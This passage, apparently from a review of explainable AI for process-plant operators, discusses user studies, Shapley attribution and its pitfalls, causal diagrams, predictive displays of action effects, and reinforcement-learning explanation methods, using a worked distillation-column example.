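| Process engineer | What is wrong, has the process changed, and can I trust the model on a new recipe? | Four Infineon engineers |
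| Developer | Which model or remedy is best, and does it meet the objectives? | 12 Siemens data scientists |

Two of the four Infineon engineers looked after daily production and mainly wanted to find faults and know that the system was still valid. The other two developed new processes and wanted a basic understanding of the algorithm, explicit confidence scores and a way to explore unusual settings, where the model would have less data. Mević and Krivić therefore propose a separate interface for each group. What the engineers wanted fits their jobs, but with two people in each group, the difference could also come from education, which ranged from high school to a doctorate, or from time at the company, which ranged from 1.5 to 25 years.

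The same explanation can suit developers better than it suits people on the factory floor. *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability of Machine Learning Models in Manufacturing* (2026) reports that developers rated written explanations higher and more consistently than workers did. Unexplained technical terms confused some of the workers, and participants wanted a short summary first, with details available if needed. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a system that predicts workers' fatigue. An attribution method identifies chest movement and maximum heart rate as the main predictors. This is useful to a data scientist, but a supervisor can't tell from it whether to arrange a break.

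### Do people ask for what helps them?

These studies are better at revealing needs that designers had overlooked than at showing how common those needs are. Firms that build or use the tools carried out much of the work. Mević is affiliated with Infineon, Siemens funded the study of its own data scientists, and ABB took part in the pulp mill project. Such firms can reach people whom outsiders would find hard to recruit, and even the EXPLAIN partners struggled to find experienced operators with time to take part. But the firms have a commercial interest in concluding that better explanations will get people to use AI.

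The findings are not fully independent, because Emmanuel Brorsson of ABB worked on both the pulp mill designs and the earlier Swedish study of flotation and pulp operators. The wording of questions also matters. The Infineon interviewers asked, "Would you like to know how AI systems make decisions?", and few engineers would answer no.

People may also ask for information they then find hard to use. The Infineon engineers wanted confidence measures, and the EXPLAIN Project recommends showing uncertainty. But the operators who tried the project's forecasting prototype varied in how well they understood the uncertainty band. The Swedish operators had similar trouble with the display of past accuracy. Mević and Krivić cite 2024 research by Nimmo and colleagues that found tensions between the explanations users prefer and the ones that work.

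Researchers can tell whether a requested explanation helps only by observing the decisions people make with it. Eleven of the 12 Siemens data scientists agreed that the revised diagrams would help them decide confidently, but Degen and colleagues did not test whether the diagrams improved their decisions.

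## Which inputs drove the advice, and are they causes?

Software usually shows which inputs drove a piece of advice through feature attribution, which scores each input. Many of these scores are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among players who had earned them together. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that six existing scoring methods had the same basic form and proposed Shapley values, under the name SHAP, as the common measure. An operator can learn from the scores which measurement affected a forecast most, but not whether the measurement is right or whether changing what it measures would help.

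### Dividing up a forecast

Suppose the column's 1.00% forecast now comes from a model that uses the feed flow and the temperature on one of the trays, the plates where vapour and liquid meet. Both readings are above normal today. An engineer can replace either reading with its normal value and run the model again:

| Readings the model receives | Forecast of heavy components |
|---|---|
| Both normal (the baseline) | 0.60% |
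| Today's feed flow, normal temperature | 0.70% |
| Normal feed flow, today's temperature | 0.80% |
| Both as they are today | 1.00% |

The two readings together raise the forecast by 0.40 percentage points. On their own they raise it by 0.10 and 0.20, so another 0.10 appears only when both are high, and the method has to divide it between them. It introduces today's readings one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds:

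- **Feed flow** adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, so its score is 0.15.
- **Tray temperature** adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its score is 0.25.

The scores add up to 0.40. For *n* inputs, the score of input *j* is

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where *S* is a set of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and *v(S)* is the forecast when only the inputs in *S* have today's values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *j*. For a column with 200 instruments the sum has nearly 10^60 terms, so software usually approximates it.

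The scores also depend on how the software fills in a missing reading. The calculation above used the normal temperature whatever the flow was. Another version uses the temperatures that usually accompany today's flow. If flow and temperature tend to rise together, either reading alone might give a forecast of 0.85%, and each input would score 0.20. Temperature would then no longer look more important than flow, even though the column and the forecast are the same.

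*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the field and concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions of this kind. It cites a 2022 comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues (2021), in *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry*, point out that changing process signals one at a time produces combinations that are unrealistic or even impossible in the plant. The model's output for a state the column can't reach has little relevance, but it is still averaged into the scores. An operator's display should at least state which conditions the scores use for comparison, such as normal operation with this product at this feed rate.

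### The same scores from a faulty thermometer

Now suppose the thermometer has drifted and the tray is really at its normal temperature. The model receives the same number as before, so the table and the scores of 0.15 and 0.25 stay the same. With a correct reading, the forecast would have been 0.70%, well inside the 0.90% limit, so the steam cut is unnecessary.

The high score is still a reason to check the thermometer first, but it doesn't show how much a faulty reading changes the forecast. Correcting the reading lowers the forecast by 0.30 points. The score is 0.25 because it averages in a case where the feed flow is normal, which it isn't today.

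Instruments with overlapping measurements can also make the ranking misleading. *Null importance* (2026) shows that an input can receive a Shapley score even if it adds no predictive information once another input is known. Thermometers on neighbouring trays might therefore split the score and each rank low, even though temperature as a whole dominates the forecast. Scoring related instruments as a group would avoid this.

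### Predicting, causing and changing the outcome

The operator needs to know an input's score, whether the input affects the product, and whether anyone in the control room can change it.

| Quantity | Does it help predict the top product? | Does it cause a change in the product? | Can the column operator change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tray temperature | Yes | No, it mostly reflects what is on the tray | Only indirectly |
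| Feed flow | Yes | Yes | No, if the unit upstream sets it |
| Steam flow | Perhaps not, if it has hardly varied in past data | Yes | Yes |

Steam might not appear on the list of important inputs, even though it is what the AI recommends changing. If steam is one of the model's inputs and is at its normal 10.0 tonnes an hour, replacing today's value with the normal one doesn't change the forecast, so steam's score is zero. Attribution only accounts for the difference between today's forecast and the baseline, so an operator looking for something to adjust needs a different calculation.

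*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) also distinguishes attribution, which divides up a single prediction, from an average causal effect, which describes how changing an input changes the outcome across many cases.

Someone who reads an input's score as its causal effect can get the direction of the effect wrong. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In its simplified model, each gram of carbohydrate raises the glucose reading by 0.4 units and diabetes raises it by 40. A high reading suggests diabetes, but less strongly if the patient ate a lot, because breakfast may account for it. Carbohydrates therefore get a negative score, which could be misread as meaning that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

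The same thing could happen in the column. Liquids boil at a higher temperature when the pressure rises, so a hot tray is weaker evidence of heavy components if the pressure is also high. A good model would lower its forecast accordingly, and pressure would get a negative score. An operator who read this as cause and effect might raise the pressure to purify the product, but higher pressure makes most mixtures harder to separate.

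Martin and Haufe correct the scores by treating the other inputs as if someone had set them by hand, which brings the carbohydrate score to zero. The correction requires a diagram of what causes what, which data alone generally can't provide. Process plants are better placed than most AI users to draw one, because their piping diagrams and material balances already describe many of the causal relations.

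An action that works may still leave the cause in place. *ACED-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find causes by experiment in simulated systems such as greenhouses and data centres. Its controls include levers, which act on the cause of a loss, and symptom relievers, which improve the outcome without addressing the cause. If a fault upstream is making the column's feed heavier, cutting the steam is a symptom reliever. It may still be the right action for the next hour, provided someone also deals with the fault.

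### Finding faults at the Boxberg power plant

Operators at a German coal-fired power plant found input scores useful for analyzing anomalies, meaning unusual states of the plant. In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues describe a dashboard for a 900-megawatt unit at Boxberg, which a team of four or five operators monitors around the clock. The dashboard flags anomalies but recommends no action.

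The researchers had more than three terabytes of signals and alarms from ten years of operation. They trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on data from normal operation. As a result, it reconstructs normal signals well but makes abnormal ones look more normal than they are. The difference between a signal and its reconstruction is the reconstruction error, and a large total error indicates an anomaly.

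Most of the dashboard comes from these errors:

- A histogram displays the strength of anomalies over time in one part of the plant, such as the system that grinds the coal.
- A ring-shaped contribution chart gives each sensor's share of the total error during an anomaly. If one sensor accounts for 60 of 100 units of error, it takes up 60% of the ring.
- A trend chart plots a sensor's actual values against the reconstructed ones, which approximate what the sensor would normally have read.
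- The histogram also highlights similar past cases, which a second model finds by comparing the pattern of errors across sensors. If the last such case turned out to be a clogged mill, this one may be too.
- A separate panel lists the alarms that occurred during the anomaly.

In September 2023 the researchers presented the dashboard at the plant operator's training centre and interviewed five operators for about 15 minutes each. Their experience ranged from a few months to 40 years, and they included control room operators and field operators, who go out to inspect and repair equipment. The operators rated each element of the dashboard from 0 ("not helpful at all") to 4 ("absolutely helpful").

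All five operators gave the contribution chart the highest rating, which put it first among the explanations. Operators said it would help them decide where to send a field operator. Most rated the trend chart "absolutely helpful", because they now have to look up a sensor's limits in another part of the control system and compare them by hand. The alarm panel also did well, which surprised the researchers because the control system already displays every alarm. Operators valued seeing related alarms together because searching for them takes time. They found similar cases useful mainly when the cause of the earlier case was already known.

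The ratings are good evidence of what the operators expected to help them, but weak evidence that the dashboard improves diagnosis, because nobody had to use it to find a fault. The dashboard ran on stored data, and the team that developed it also conducted the interviews. The EXPLAIN project's final report, *Sachbericht zum Verwendungsnachweis*, mentions favourable evaluations with operators from two of the company's plants.

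The largest slice of the ring may also belong to a healthy sensor. *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2022) describes "smearing", in which a fault in one variable raises the contributions of others, so the traditional contribution method does not always rank the faulty sensor first. That study used principal component analysis, a simpler way of compressing data than an autoencoder, but an autoencoder also reconstructs signals jointly and could have the same problem.

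Knowing where a fault is does not establish what caused it. *Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection and Explained Fault Localization in Industrial Cooling Systems* (2022) uses reconstruction errors to identify the affected signals, then a separate look-up table to link those signals to a subsystem. At Boxberg, the operators make that link using their experience and the field operator's inspection.

### Locating a fault and judging a forecast

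The Boxberg ratings and the Swedish study, in which many control room operators misread a chart of input weights, can both hold because the two groups used their charts for different tasks. A Boxberg operator who knows that something is wrong wants to know where to look, and a short list of sensors with unusual readings gives most of that information. The Swedish operators had to judge where a process was heading, and a list of the inputs that a model weighted heavily doesn't show whether its forecast is right.

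The numbers also meant different things. At Boxberg, a large contribution meant a sensor was behaving differently from normal, which operators already look for in their trend displays. In the Swedish plants, a large weight meant the model relied on a sensor, even if its reading was normal. The Swedish chart worked best when it directed operators to particular sensors, which agrees with the Boxberg result.

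Some of the difference probably comes from the methods. The Swedish researchers asked operators to predict a hidden forecast, and the task exposed misunderstandings that a 15-minute interview about helpfulness could easily have missed.

A recommendation such as the steam cut raises both kinds of question. The operator has to find out what has changed in the column and decide whether the forecast of 1.00% is credible. A Boxberg-style chart would help with the first.

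### What to display beside the score

For the steam cut, a more useful explanation of the inputs might look like this, with invented figures:

| Measurement | Score | Now | Expected | Age of reading | Condition of the instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed flow | +0.15 | 42 t/h | 40 t/h | 10 seconds | Agrees with the meter upstream |
| Tray temperature | +0.25 | 88.0 °C | 85.5 °C | 10 seconds | Disagrees with neighbouring trays |
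| Steam flow | 0 | 10.0 t/h | 10.0 t/h | 10 seconds | No fault found |
| Heavy components in the feed | Not an input | 31% | 30% | 6 hours | Laboratory sample |

The expected value lets an operator check the score. It could come from a physical model, from other sensors or, as at Boxberg, from an autoencoder. If the software calculated it from the suspect thermometer's own readings, it would hide the fault.

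Checks on the instruments would have caught the drifting thermometer. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (2024) reports a test in which staff at METL, an experimental facility, added a false 10 °C to a thermometer's output. The diagnostic software calculated residuals, the differences between measurements and the values a model predicts. Five residuals responded, a pattern that only a fault in that thermometer produces in that system. The error was large and sudden, and slow drift is harder to detect.

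The age of a reading matters because an old value looks the same on a screen as a new one. The feed composition in the table is six hours old. If the plant has since switched feed tanks, the 31% figure describes material that has already left the column.

The last row is there because the model doesn't use the feed's composition, so no attribution method could score it. Engineers who know the process have to decide which missing measurements the display should list. Sensors don't record some evidence, such as the strange engine noises a field operator at Boxberg mentioned.

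### When the product changes

A list of important inputs can also become wrong when the plant starts making something else. *Data in Context* (2021), a review led by psychologists and engineers at TU Dresden, uses the example of an operator whose machine packs chocolate bars. Settings that break milk chocolate may leave dark chocolate intact. A high temperature matters less when the machine runs slowly. The cause of a fault may not appear in the machine's own data at all, because it can lie in the moulding unit, where a change takes about an hour to show in the bars.

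The review draws on psychological research to explain why this is difficult for people. They adapt quite well when the relative influence of familiar measurements shifts, but find it much harder when a measurement they have learned to ignore becomes relevant. Telling operators when a measurement's relevance has changed would therefore help. One of the review's sample messages reads, "High temperature is less problematic now, because you have reduced machine speed".

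Software needs a description of how the parts of the plant relate before it can generate such messages. The review proposes connecting live data to formal models of products, machines and known faults. If a model shows that a storage buffer feeds only the fourth of four packing machines, the software can rule out the buffer as the cause of a fault on the first three. The software could also report that an important measurement, such as the state of the packaging material, is unavailable. These are design proposals based on psychological findings, and the review did not test them on operators.

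Changing products also affects the Shapley calculation. If the baseline is an average over everything the column makes, then after a switch to a heavier product the scores will mostly reflect the switch, which the operator already knows about. With a baseline for the current product, the scores would instead reflect what is unusual today.

### Showing the causal chain

Another approach is to show how the plant works and mark where the trouble is. TU Dresden's *Comparison of projects on industrial fault diagnosis* distinguishes helping people understand the algorithm from helping operators understand production. For the first aim, some of the university's projects highlight the parts of an image that an algorithm used. For the second, a project running from 2024 to 2027 uses causal diagrams. *Modellieren und Visualisieren von Kausalbeziehungen in Prozessketten*, the page on that project from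 the German research funder DFG, explains that many faults in processing and packaging start in earlier production steps, often without the operators' knowledge.

Someone has to build the causal diagram. *PlantGraphExpert* (2026) describes a tool that represents a chemical plant as a network, so users can trace flows, examine control loops and explore how physical and chemical phenomena relate to process settings. *Data Driven Diagnosis for Large Cyber-Physical-Systems with Minimal Prior Information* (2025) combines anomaly detection with a causal graph of a system's subsystems. Engineers must supply this graph or obtain it by other methods. *LMT* (2026) instead learns a graph from alarm records. In its example, alarms on the feed side tend to precede alarms in the reactor. This order is a useful lead for an engineer but doesn't prove a cause, because a fast sensor can raise an alarm before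 a slower one that is closer to the fault.

A display can also combine attribution scores with a causal model. *Concept of understandable diagnostic cause visualization with explainable AI* (Shin, Kang and colleagues) proposes one for nuclear plants. A neural network first diagnoses an abnormal event using 391 measurements from 30 systems and components. An attribution method scores the measurements, and a model of how mass and energy flow through the plant removes high-scoring ones that don't fit that flow. The remaining components appear on a map of the plant.

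The map would be quicker to read than 391 scores, but the filter removes the very inputs that might reveal a bad diagnosis. If the network relied on a pump with no physical connection to the event, the display would omit the pump and look convincing when the operator should be suspicious. A safer design would keep the map simple and add a warning when much of the score comes from inputs that the flow model rejects.

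Experiments suggest that causal diagrams may help operators only modestly. In *Complex causal diagrams of faults*, Schmidt, Klausing and colleagues gave people a diagram of chocolate production with 88 variables and asked them to identify possible causes of faults. The participants identified most causal relations correctly but often missed long chains and indirect paths. Operators would most need a diagram for those relations, since short ones are easier to learn on the job.

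Understanding the causal chain may not change the choice of action either. Müller (2026), in *Treating symptoms or root causes*, tested 47 people on an unfamiliar subject, trimming horses' hooves. For each of five hoof problems, participants rated six treatments and chose the best. One treatment only relieved the symptom, for example by disinfecting an infected crack, while others corrected the hoof imbalance that had caused it. The causal information provided ranged from none to a full diagram with the treatment's path highlighted.

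Any causal information stopped people from choosing harmful or irrelevant treatments, which about 11% had chosen without it. With the full diagram, 23% chose the treatment that acted earliest in the chain, up from 4%. But 47% still chose to treat the symptom, compared with 53% of those who had no causal information. Some participants said afterwards that they had preferred the one-step option because it seemed most directly connected with the problem.

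The participants were novices, and some may have thought the crack had to be disinfected whatever else was done. Experienced operators might choose differently. Still, the result suggests that a causal display for the column needs more than the chain from the upstream fault through the heavier feed to the top product. It should also mark where the steam cut acts on that chain and show clearly that the feed will stay heavy until someone repairs the fault.

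## What will happen if the advice is followed, and when?

After checking the inputs behind the steam cut, the operator needs to know what the cut will do to the column. A single predicted figure, such as 0.80% heavy components in the top product, does not show how long the change will take or what would happen to the product if the steam stayed the same. The operator needs both facts before agreeing to the cut, and again afterwards to tell whether it is working.

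Control room staff already track how measurements change over time. In *ACT-R based human digital twin to enhance operators’ performance in process industries*, a 2023 study, 11 people acted as operators and had to bring a simulated process back to normal after a disturbance. They typically read the trend panel for the main measurements and then moved the control. A forecast that extends the trend lines would fit that routine.

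### The response to the steam cut

Suppose that a tray near the top of the column eventually cools by 4 °C for each tonne an hour that the operator takes off the steam. Engineers call this ratio the gain, *K*. Suppose also that the response is first-order, which means that it starts at once and slows down as it approaches its final value. After a time *t*, the temperature has changed by

ΔT(t) = K × Δu × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

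where Δu is the change in steam and τ is the time constant, here 20 minutes. The recommended cut is half a tonne an hour, so the final fall is 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 °C. In this column, each degree of cooling takes 0.1 percentage points off the heavy components in the top product. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the AI's forecast has just come true, so the product stands at 1.00% and would stay there if nobody acted.

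| Time after the cut | Fall in tray temperature | Heavy components, steam cut | Heavy components, steam unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 0 °C | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 10 minutes | 0.79 °C | 0.92% | 1.00% |
| 20 minutes | 1.26 °C | 0.87% | 1.00% |
| 60 minutes | 1.90 °C | 0.81% | 1.00% |
| Eventually | 2.0 °C | 0.80% | 1.00% |

The product comes back within its 0.90% limit after about 14 minutes. An operator who expects the full effect within ten minutes will find the product still over the limit and the tray less than halfway to its new temperature. The advice would seem to have failed, although the column is responding normally. The operator might then reverse the steam cut, or cut the steam by another half tonne. The second cut would eventually bring the product down to 0.60%, much purer than the customer requires, and send more saleable light components out of the bottom.

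With the predicted path on the screen, the operator can see that 0.92% is expected at that moment. The operator can also use the path to spot a real failure early. If the product is still at 1.00% after 20 minutes, the steam valve may not have moved, or the model may be wrong about the column.

Few columns respond this neatly. An analyser that takes ten minutes to deliver its result would show the product crossing the limit after 24 minutes instead of 14, so the display should plot both the predicted product and the predicted instrument reading. Some processes first move the wrong way, which engineers call an inverse response. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a simulation in which two pumps feed four connected water tanks and an AI controller has to hold the two lower tanks at set levels. When the target for one tank changes, its level at first moves away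 from the new target, and someone watching could easily think that the controller had made a mistake.

TalkToAgent answers typed questions about the controller by running the simulation forward. Kim and colleagues asked it what would happen if the pumps did the opposite. In that simulation, the wrong-way movement in the first tank shrank immediately, but it grew in the other tank, and control became worse overall. This result justified the controller's odd-looking action better than a list of influential inputs could have. However, no operators took part in the study, and the researchers judged the explanations themselves.

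A forecast also has to be long enough to include the effect. A first-order process completes 95% of its change after three time constants, which is an hour for this column. The 90-minute forecast in the adjustable graph for pulp mills would often end too soon.

### Comparing the advice with doing nothing

In the table, the product would have stayed at 1.00% without the cut, so the cut caused any fall. Usually something else is changing too. Suppose the feed keeps getting heavier and would have pushed the product from 1.00% to 1.10% over the next hour. The cut lowers the result by 0.19 points, as the AI predicted, and the product ends the hour at 0.91%. An operator who compares this with the starting figure sees a fall of only 0.09 points and may conclude that the cut had about half the predicted effect. The operator now needs a slightly larger cut because the feed has changed, not because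 the prediction was wrong.

*Deep Learning Model for Predicting Future Trends of NPP Parameters* (Jung, Bae and Lee, 2024) describes a forecasting tool for nuclear plants that makes this comparison. One neural network predicts how the plant would develop without the operator's latest action. A second adds to that prediction the difference that the action makes. In one simulated accident, coolant is leaking from the reactor circuit and an operator mistakenly opens a relief valve. The coolant temperature falls in both predictions, but it falls faster in the one that includes the action, which shows the valve's effect. If the display showed only that prediction, the operator couldn't tell how much of the fall came from the leak and how much from the valve.

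Adding the second line did not reduce accuracy. On 35 test runs, the typical error was about 1.9% of each variable's range, almost the same as for the best earlier model, which drew only one line. Jung and colleagues suggest showing the gap just before the operator confirms an action, but they did not test the display with operators. The network they tested also uses readings from the moment the action is complete. To preview an action nobody has taken yet, the software would first have to estimate those readings.

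*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) similarly proposes a screen that shows the planned path of every aircraft and the points at which the system would issue each instruction. Controllers could then check that the aircraft stay far enough apart. The screen would show the system's reasons for the plan only if a controller asked for them.

Operators often have options besides following the advice or doing nothing. The column operator could also raise the reflux. Either change also affects the bottom of the column, so the operator would want to see both products under each option. A good display would also draw a band around each line to show how far off the prediction might be.

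### Why past operation can mislead a forecast

AI developers often train forecasting models on years of plant records. Such a model can accurately predict what usually happens next and still mispredict the effect of an action, because operators and automatic controllers were reacting to the plant throughout those years.

Suppose operators have always run the column on 10.0 tonnes of steam an hour when the feed was light, which gave 0.80% heavy components in the top product. When the feed was heavy, they cut the steam to 9.5, which gave 0.85%. Without the cut, the heavy feed would have given 1.05%, but the records contain no such case because the operators always made the cut. In a model fitted only to the steam and purity records, less steam will go with a less pure product. The model will therefore predict that cutting the steam raises heavy components by 0.05 points, when with a heavy feed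 it actually lowers them by 0.20.

Including the feed in the model might not solve the problem. If the operators cut the steam every time the feed was heavy, nobody can use the records to separate the effect of the steam from that of the feed. An automatic controller can hide the steam's effect even more. If it adjusts the steam all day to hold a tray at 85.5 °C, the steam varies but the temperature hardly does, so a model may show no effect of steam on temperature.

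The forecast for doing nothing can be wrong for the same reason. When the feed is heavy, a model trained on these records would forecast 0.85%, because the product has always reached that level on such days after the operators' usual steam cut. An operator who left the steam alone because of this forecast would get 1.05%.

To learn what an action does, a model needs records of people taking different actions in the same conditions. Engineers can get some by moving the steam up and down in small planned steps that don't depend on the state of the column. Jung and colleagues simulated 1,153 accident runs for training, varying the timing and size of the operator's actions and including runs with no action. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) warns that data collected only under a system's existing way of acting may cover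 too few alternatives and give biased estimates. The mathematical guarantee for the paper's method requires the system to keep trying every action in every situation. No plant could allow that, so most of the variety has to come from simulation.

### Physical simulations and learned models

A physical simulation calculates how a plant will respond from equations for its flows of material and energy, so it can predict the result of an action nobody has tried. Running one beside the real system is an old idea. *A Fundamental Study of Predictive Display Systems*, Warner's report for NASA, examined a technique in which a computer repeatedly simulates the system faster than real time and shows the operator the predicted response. The prediction depends on assumptions about future control inputs and disturbances. For the column, these might be that nobody changes the reflux and that the feed stays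 the same.

Detailed simulations can be too slow for this use. According to Jung and colleagues, the programs that calculate water and heat flow in nuclear plants are accurate, but they can't simulate a whole plant in real time. A simulation also has to match the equipment's current condition. If deposits have built up in the reboiler, equations that describe a clean one will predict the wrong response.

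Learned models are fast, but many of them predict one step ahead and then use that prediction as the starting point for the next, so small errors accumulate. With a time constant of 20 minutes, 95.1% of the column's remaining temperature change is left after each minute. A model that learned 96% instead, but was otherwise correct, would predict the first few minutes almost perfectly, yet it would predict a final fall of 2.4 °C instead of 2.0 °C. Ruggeri and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating each future step directly, and the nuclear plant networks avoid it by producing their whole ten-minute forecast at once.

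Those networks combine the two approaches, because they learned from simulated accidents. They have the speed of a learned model, and their training included mistakes that nobody would make on purpose in a real reactor. They also inherit any errors in the simulator. The test runs came from the same simplified simulator as the training runs, so the good results show that the networks imitate the simulator well, but not how well the simulator matches a real plant.

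Another combination keeps the physical equations and trains a model only on the difference between their predictions and the plant's measurements. This suits the column because the equations would predict the direction and rough size of its response to steam, and the model would correct for the dirty reboiler. If the correction suddenly became large, engineers would know that the equations no longer described the equipment.

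### Explaining advice by its outcomes

Some AI systems find their recommendations by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, usually in a simulation, to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a score that the designers define. For the column it could be the value of the products, minus a penalty when the top product exceeds its limit. The software judges an action by its value, which is the discounted sum of the rewards it expects to follow:

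Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here *s* is the present state of the column, *a* is the action, and *r₀*, *r₁*, *r₂* are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over all possible outcomes, assuming that the software also chooses every later action. That assumption may not hold in a control room, because an operator who accepts this recommendation may refuse the next one.

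A value is a single number, so it doesn't show when things happen. In this invented example, a lighter feed will arrive in an hour, and the software compares cutting the steam now with leaving it alone, using a discount factor of 0.9 per hour.

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cut the steam:** expected reward | 50 | 50 | 50 | 135.5 |
| Chance of exceeding the limit | 5% | 2% | 2% | |
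| **Leave the steam:** expected reward | 41 | 60 | 50 | 135.5 |
| Chance of exceeding the limit | 90% | 5% | 2% | |

The software has no basis for ranking the two actions. If the steam stays at 10.0, the product will probably breach its limit in the first hour, but the column will yield more in the second hour. An operator whose product goes into a large tank, where it can mix with purer material, might accept this. If the product is going straight to a customer, the operator should cut the steam.

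Temporal policy decomposition, the method that Ruggeri and colleagues developed, produces the kind of rows shown in the table. For a chosen outcome *o*, it estimates the expected result *h* steps from now:

O_h(s, a) = E[ o_h ], so that Q_o(s, a) = O₀ + γO₁ + γ²O₂ + …

If *o* is an event, such as exceeding a limit, then O_h is the probability of that event at step *h*. To find each O_h, the method learns the discounted total over one step, two steps and so on. It then subtracts each total from the next to get the contribution of a single step, and divides that by the step's discount.

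Ruggeri and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated taxi with limited fuel. Each move has a 10% chance of running into traffic, which burns fuel without moving the taxi. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi would probably pick up its passenger after four or five steps and finish the trip after nine or ten. With 9 units, it would probably go to the gas station first. An observer would have had trouble guessing this threshold without the explanation.

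In another situation the taxi's best move was south, even though this carried about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. Going east, which meant refuelling first, was about as risky and made the trip longer. An operator who saw only the prediction for going south might have overruled the software. Before rejecting a recommended action because of a worrying prediction, an operator needs the same prediction for the alternative.

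Predictions may be less reliable for actions the software rejected than for those it chose. On average, the estimated probabilities were very close to the exact ones, which the researchers could calculate because the taxi's world is small. But the largest error in the probability of running out of fuel averaged about 0.17 for chosen actions and 0.34 for rejected ones. The method also tended to underestimate probabilities, which is dangerous when the event is a breach or an accident.

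*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes temporal reward decomposition, which changes the neural network itself so that it outputs the expected reward for each of the next *N* steps, plus one figure for everything later. In the paper's simplest example, a drone can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 point each, or up to a treasure chest worth 4 points. The total discounted rewards are close, at 3.52 for the coins and 3.26 for the chest. The separate discounted rewards are 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81 for the coins, and 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3.26 for the chest.

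The method also worked on networks that play Atari video games, and the networks scored about as well after retraining as before. In one game, Towers and colleagues compared the predicted rewards for firing now and for waiting. Firing brought a reward sooner, but the two predictions were the same once waiting had brought it too. In a control room, an operator could learn from a result like this that there was time to call the laboratory before deciding.

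Rewards are harder for an operator to interpret than temperatures or the chance of a breach. The lower reward in the first hour of the table could mean impure product or a poor yield. Kim and colleagues therefore split the reward by objective as well as by time. In the tank example, this showed that the controller first concentrated on the level in one lower tank and then corrected both. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) shows the paths after the chosen action and an alternative, with bars for the parts of the reward that each action is expected to earn.

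These methods have had little testing on people, and most of it has involved games. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), participants had to work out which of four goals a game-playing program was pursuing, such as eating dots or losing a life. They were right 34.9% of the time with a summary based on temporal reward decomposition, compared with 25% for guessing. Another method designed to explain future outcomes did best, at 53.0%. Recognising a program's goal differs from judging its advice, but the result suggests that most people learn little from a list of future rewards without further help.

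A related kind of explanation describes a similar situation in which the software would have chosen a different action. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have so far applied such explanations only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

### The early-warning experiment

The closest test in a process plant setting is older and used a simpler kind of prediction. In *Quantifying the effectiveness of an alarm management system through human factors studies*, Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues (2014) tested whether people find faults better when they know which alarms are coming. They had 61 chemical engineering students watch a simulated distillation column with 23 measurements, eight of which had alarms. After a fault, such as a failing reflux pump, the students chose its cause from a list. They got 1 point for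 the right cause and half a point for a wrong cause in the right part of the column.

Each student did three tasks with warnings of future alarms and three without. The researchers treated the first task of each kind as practice and left it out of the results.

| | With early warning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to a diagnosis | 124 seconds | 144 seconds |
| Mean accuracy, all students | 0.65 | 0.70 |
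| Mean accuracy, strongest third | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Mean accuracy, weakest third | 0.29 | 0.46 |

With the warnings, the students finished 20 seconds sooner on average, and the difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.033). Their accuracy fell slightly, but the drop could easily be chance (p = 0.174). The warnings came an average of 28 seconds before the alarms, and Adhitya and colleagues conclude that the students probably reasoned as before and just started earlier.

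The fall in accuracy among the weakest students is a warning sign, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The researchers formed the groups afterwards, from the same scores that showed the fall, and reported no separate significance test for it. The strongest third had at least 3.5 points out of 4, so their accuracy could hardly have changed much between conditions. If the fall is real, the students' mouse clicks may help explain it. With warnings, the weakest students spent a larger share of their clicks on measurements relevant to the fault (89%, up from 78%), yet they chose the wrong cause more often. They checked the right measurements but misread them, perhaps because the warnings made them hurry. Most students still liked the feature, and 77% rated the predictions as helpful.

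The experiment tested only one part of what the column operator needs, a warning of what will happen if nobody acts. The system proposed no action, and the students could not act on the column, so the results don't show whether people judge a recommendation better when they can see its predicted effects. They do show that people can get correct information about the future sooner and use it without becoming more accurate.

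The newer *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, published in December 2025, tested a predictive display on a very different task, compensating for the delay when someone drives a car remotely. With a delay of 150 milliseconds, the display made no significant difference to driving performance or safety, and drivers coped well without it. This is weak evidence about a column with a time constant of 20 minutes, where nobody can see the effect of a change by waiting a moment.

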